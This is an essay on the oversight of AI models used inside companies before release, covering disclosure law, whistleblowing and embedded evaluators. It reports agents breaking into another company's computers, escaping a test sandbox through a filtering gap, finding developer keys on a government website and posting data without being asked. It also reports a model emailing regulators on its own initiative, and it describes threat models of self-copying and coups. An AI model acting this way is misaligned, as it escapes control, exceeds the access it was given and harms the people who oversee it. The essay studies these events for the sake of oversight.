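*Internal deployment* is a company's use of an AI model in its own work before, or without, releasing it. Outsiders usually hear about such models when a company has a success to announce. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis places them, up from 41.6 percent. In October another unreleased Claude model found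 the core of the method in Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which overturned a widely held assumption about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. Mathematicians could check both proofs but could not test what else the models could do.

Companies have less reason to advertise a model that behaves badly. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the delay, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

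Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, warned in 2025 that hardly any rules covered internal deployment. It described two main dangers. The first is that a company uses a model in its own research before anyone notices that the model has unintended aims. Such a model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. The second is that a few people inside the company gain a great deal of power from a model that nobody outside knows about.

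Tests on a finished product come too late to catch problems that cause harm during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The problem arose at a much earlier stage of development than outside testers normally see. Apollo also argues that the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and outsiders cannot learn about those by testing the model.

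The delay before release also hides more when research speeds up. If a company uses each model for four months before releasing it and its rate of progress doubles, those four months hide as much progress as eight used to.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Brinsa summarises it, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI, with a good deal of uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Nobody yet knows how far the gains extend to open-ended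 research.

### What OpenAI's board heard

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

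Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited an outside law firm's review, which concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, later wrote that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

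This reply explains why managers might not have thought the launch worth mentioning, but it does not contradict Toner's account of what happened. Her "board" presumably means the outside directors, since Altman and two other executives were also members. The evidence on ChatGPT shows that managers failed to inform directors who were entitled to know, but it does not show that they intended to deceive them. The allegation about safety processes is more serious because, if true, it amounts to concealment. But OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm's review, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence.

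The journalist Keach Hagey later reported a similar episode, in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI's outside directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, rather than through the company's formal reports.

### What the law requires

California's main law on the subject, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. The plan must also cover models used only inside the company.

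AI companies covered by California's law must publish a report when they release a new model, but not when they only use it internally. Instead, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so one state office could know something about a dangerous internal model while the public knew only that such summaries exist.

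SB 53 comes close to putting the distinction between confidentiality and concealment into law. Companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe, as far as they can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies that use data centres costing tens of billions.

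New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law more closely, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside the company | Confidential summaries to a state office, normally every three months | Similar | Unclear, because most duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market |
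| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report "without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | The state's general whistleblower law | Protection for workers and contractors who report breaches |

European developers and those selling in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training has passed, or will pass, $10^{25}$ operations. In principle, this gives officials notice while the model is still in training. But the law exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that a company uses for years in its own research.

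California defines an incident narrowly. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many warning signs that an overseer would want to hear about don't meet this definition.

### Who may report a problem

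SB 53 protects employees who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Its specific protection does not cover employees in unrelated jobs or those who speak to journalists. The law also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, an arrangement OpenAI's directors did not have in 2022.

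Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then cancelled these terms and said it had never used them to take anyone's shares. Such terms restrict even criticism that reveals no trade secrets, and former employees are among the people best able to tell overseers what has gone wrong.

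OpenAI says its current policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. The company introduced an anonymous telephone line in April 2024. The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct, giving them as an example of unauthorised disclosure. A company is entitled to protect its secrets from reporters, but Uber's and Theranos's deceptions both became public because employees spoke to a newspaper.

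Reporting internally is also risky. AIWI, a group that advises AI insiders, cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that many companies punish the kind of report they ask employees to make. Most employees probably tell a manager first, so the figure doesn't show that going to a regulator is safer.

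### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet found a gap in its test environment's filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed the escape and announced that it was pausing training of its most advanced models.

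| What happened | When | When OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites | Summer 2026 | 25 September |
| An agent escaped its test environment | 20 September | 25 September |
| OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models | By 25 September | 25 September |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | 28 September |

Five days is quick compared with the delays at Volkswagen or Boeing, but the summer incidents took longer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes how agents found developer keys for a Department of Education website, though they gathered only public information. In another case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI warned the agencies involved.

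Transluce, another evaluator, said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into the Department of Education's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this and said it was still reviewing the summer's events. It may not have known the full story, and the evidence does not show that it was hiding anything.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report any of this, since no one was hurt. Incident reports to California are confidential, so the public might not know if OpenAI had filed one. Readers learned of the pause because OpenAI chose to publish it, and a company that feared losing customers or investors could have kept it secret.

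### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Access widened after that. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR saw unredacted internal material and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR needed these companies' approval to publish their private information.

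In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive.

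Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can, however, require them to remove some sensitive information.

In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published three weeks later, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers when a redaction affected its findings, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder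 responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, because a rival could benefit from learning what had made Anthropic's research faster. Only METR and Anthropic know whether every redaction was necessary. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

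OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose terms differ:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | What it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models subvert human control | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Its assessment, under OpenAI's publication terms |
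| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing the company's own tests of its models | Its independent view of those tests |
| Goodfire | Analysing what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons from the work as it progresses |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential condition. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and the public would then at least know there was something to ask about. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot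 with OpenAI* similarly sets out the conditions under which its staff will work.

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantial conversation, which would deter employees who have something to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

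Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of models. It has also criticised Anthropic, judging in May 2026 that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because that part relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026).

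Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot make the supervisor leave. METR can publish its findings but cannot order changes, and it would lose its access if Anthropic withdrew the invitation.

### If agents replace the witnesses

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and AI may reduce the number of employees who know. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) makes a version of this argument about small groups using AI to seize power. In the past, such groups needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If AI systems do that work and obey only the leaders, the leaders need far fewer helpers. The paper therefore recommends that companies share access to their most capable systems among several groups and check models for hidden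 loyalties.

Replacing employees with AI agents could leave fewer people able to expose a company's wrongdoing. Volkswagen needed many engineers to write and refine its emissions-cheating software, and one of them eventually disobeyed instructions and told regulators. An AI agent writing the same software might have no qualms about it. SB 53's whistleblower protection would also cover fewer people if agents took over the work of assessing risks.

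This has not happened yet. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster research, so the number of potential witnesses there seems to be growing. Agents might also report wrongdoing or refuse to take part in it. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about apparent fraud when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic worried that a model might do this based on misleading evidence. Whether an agent reports its employer depends largely on how the employer or the agent's vendor trained it.

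Agents leave better records than people. Two engineers can agree in a corridor to hide a test result, but someone who wants thousands of agents to hide it has to give them instructions, and a computer normally stores those instructions along with the agents' actions. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR established that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Investigators questioning 1,200 people would rarely get such exact numbers.

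Outside suppliers have records too. A utility knows how much electricity a data centre uses, and a cloud company knows how many chips its customer has rented. These records could reveal a large training run that a company had denied, but not what the model could do or what its owners were using it for. Some suppliers also have money at stake. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing and have invested in it, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI.

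The most revealing records are those an AI company keeps about its own agents, and it can delete them, just as Volkswagen employees deleted records. California requires companies to keep for five years the full versions of documents they publish with redactions, but it does not require them to keep their agents' logs.
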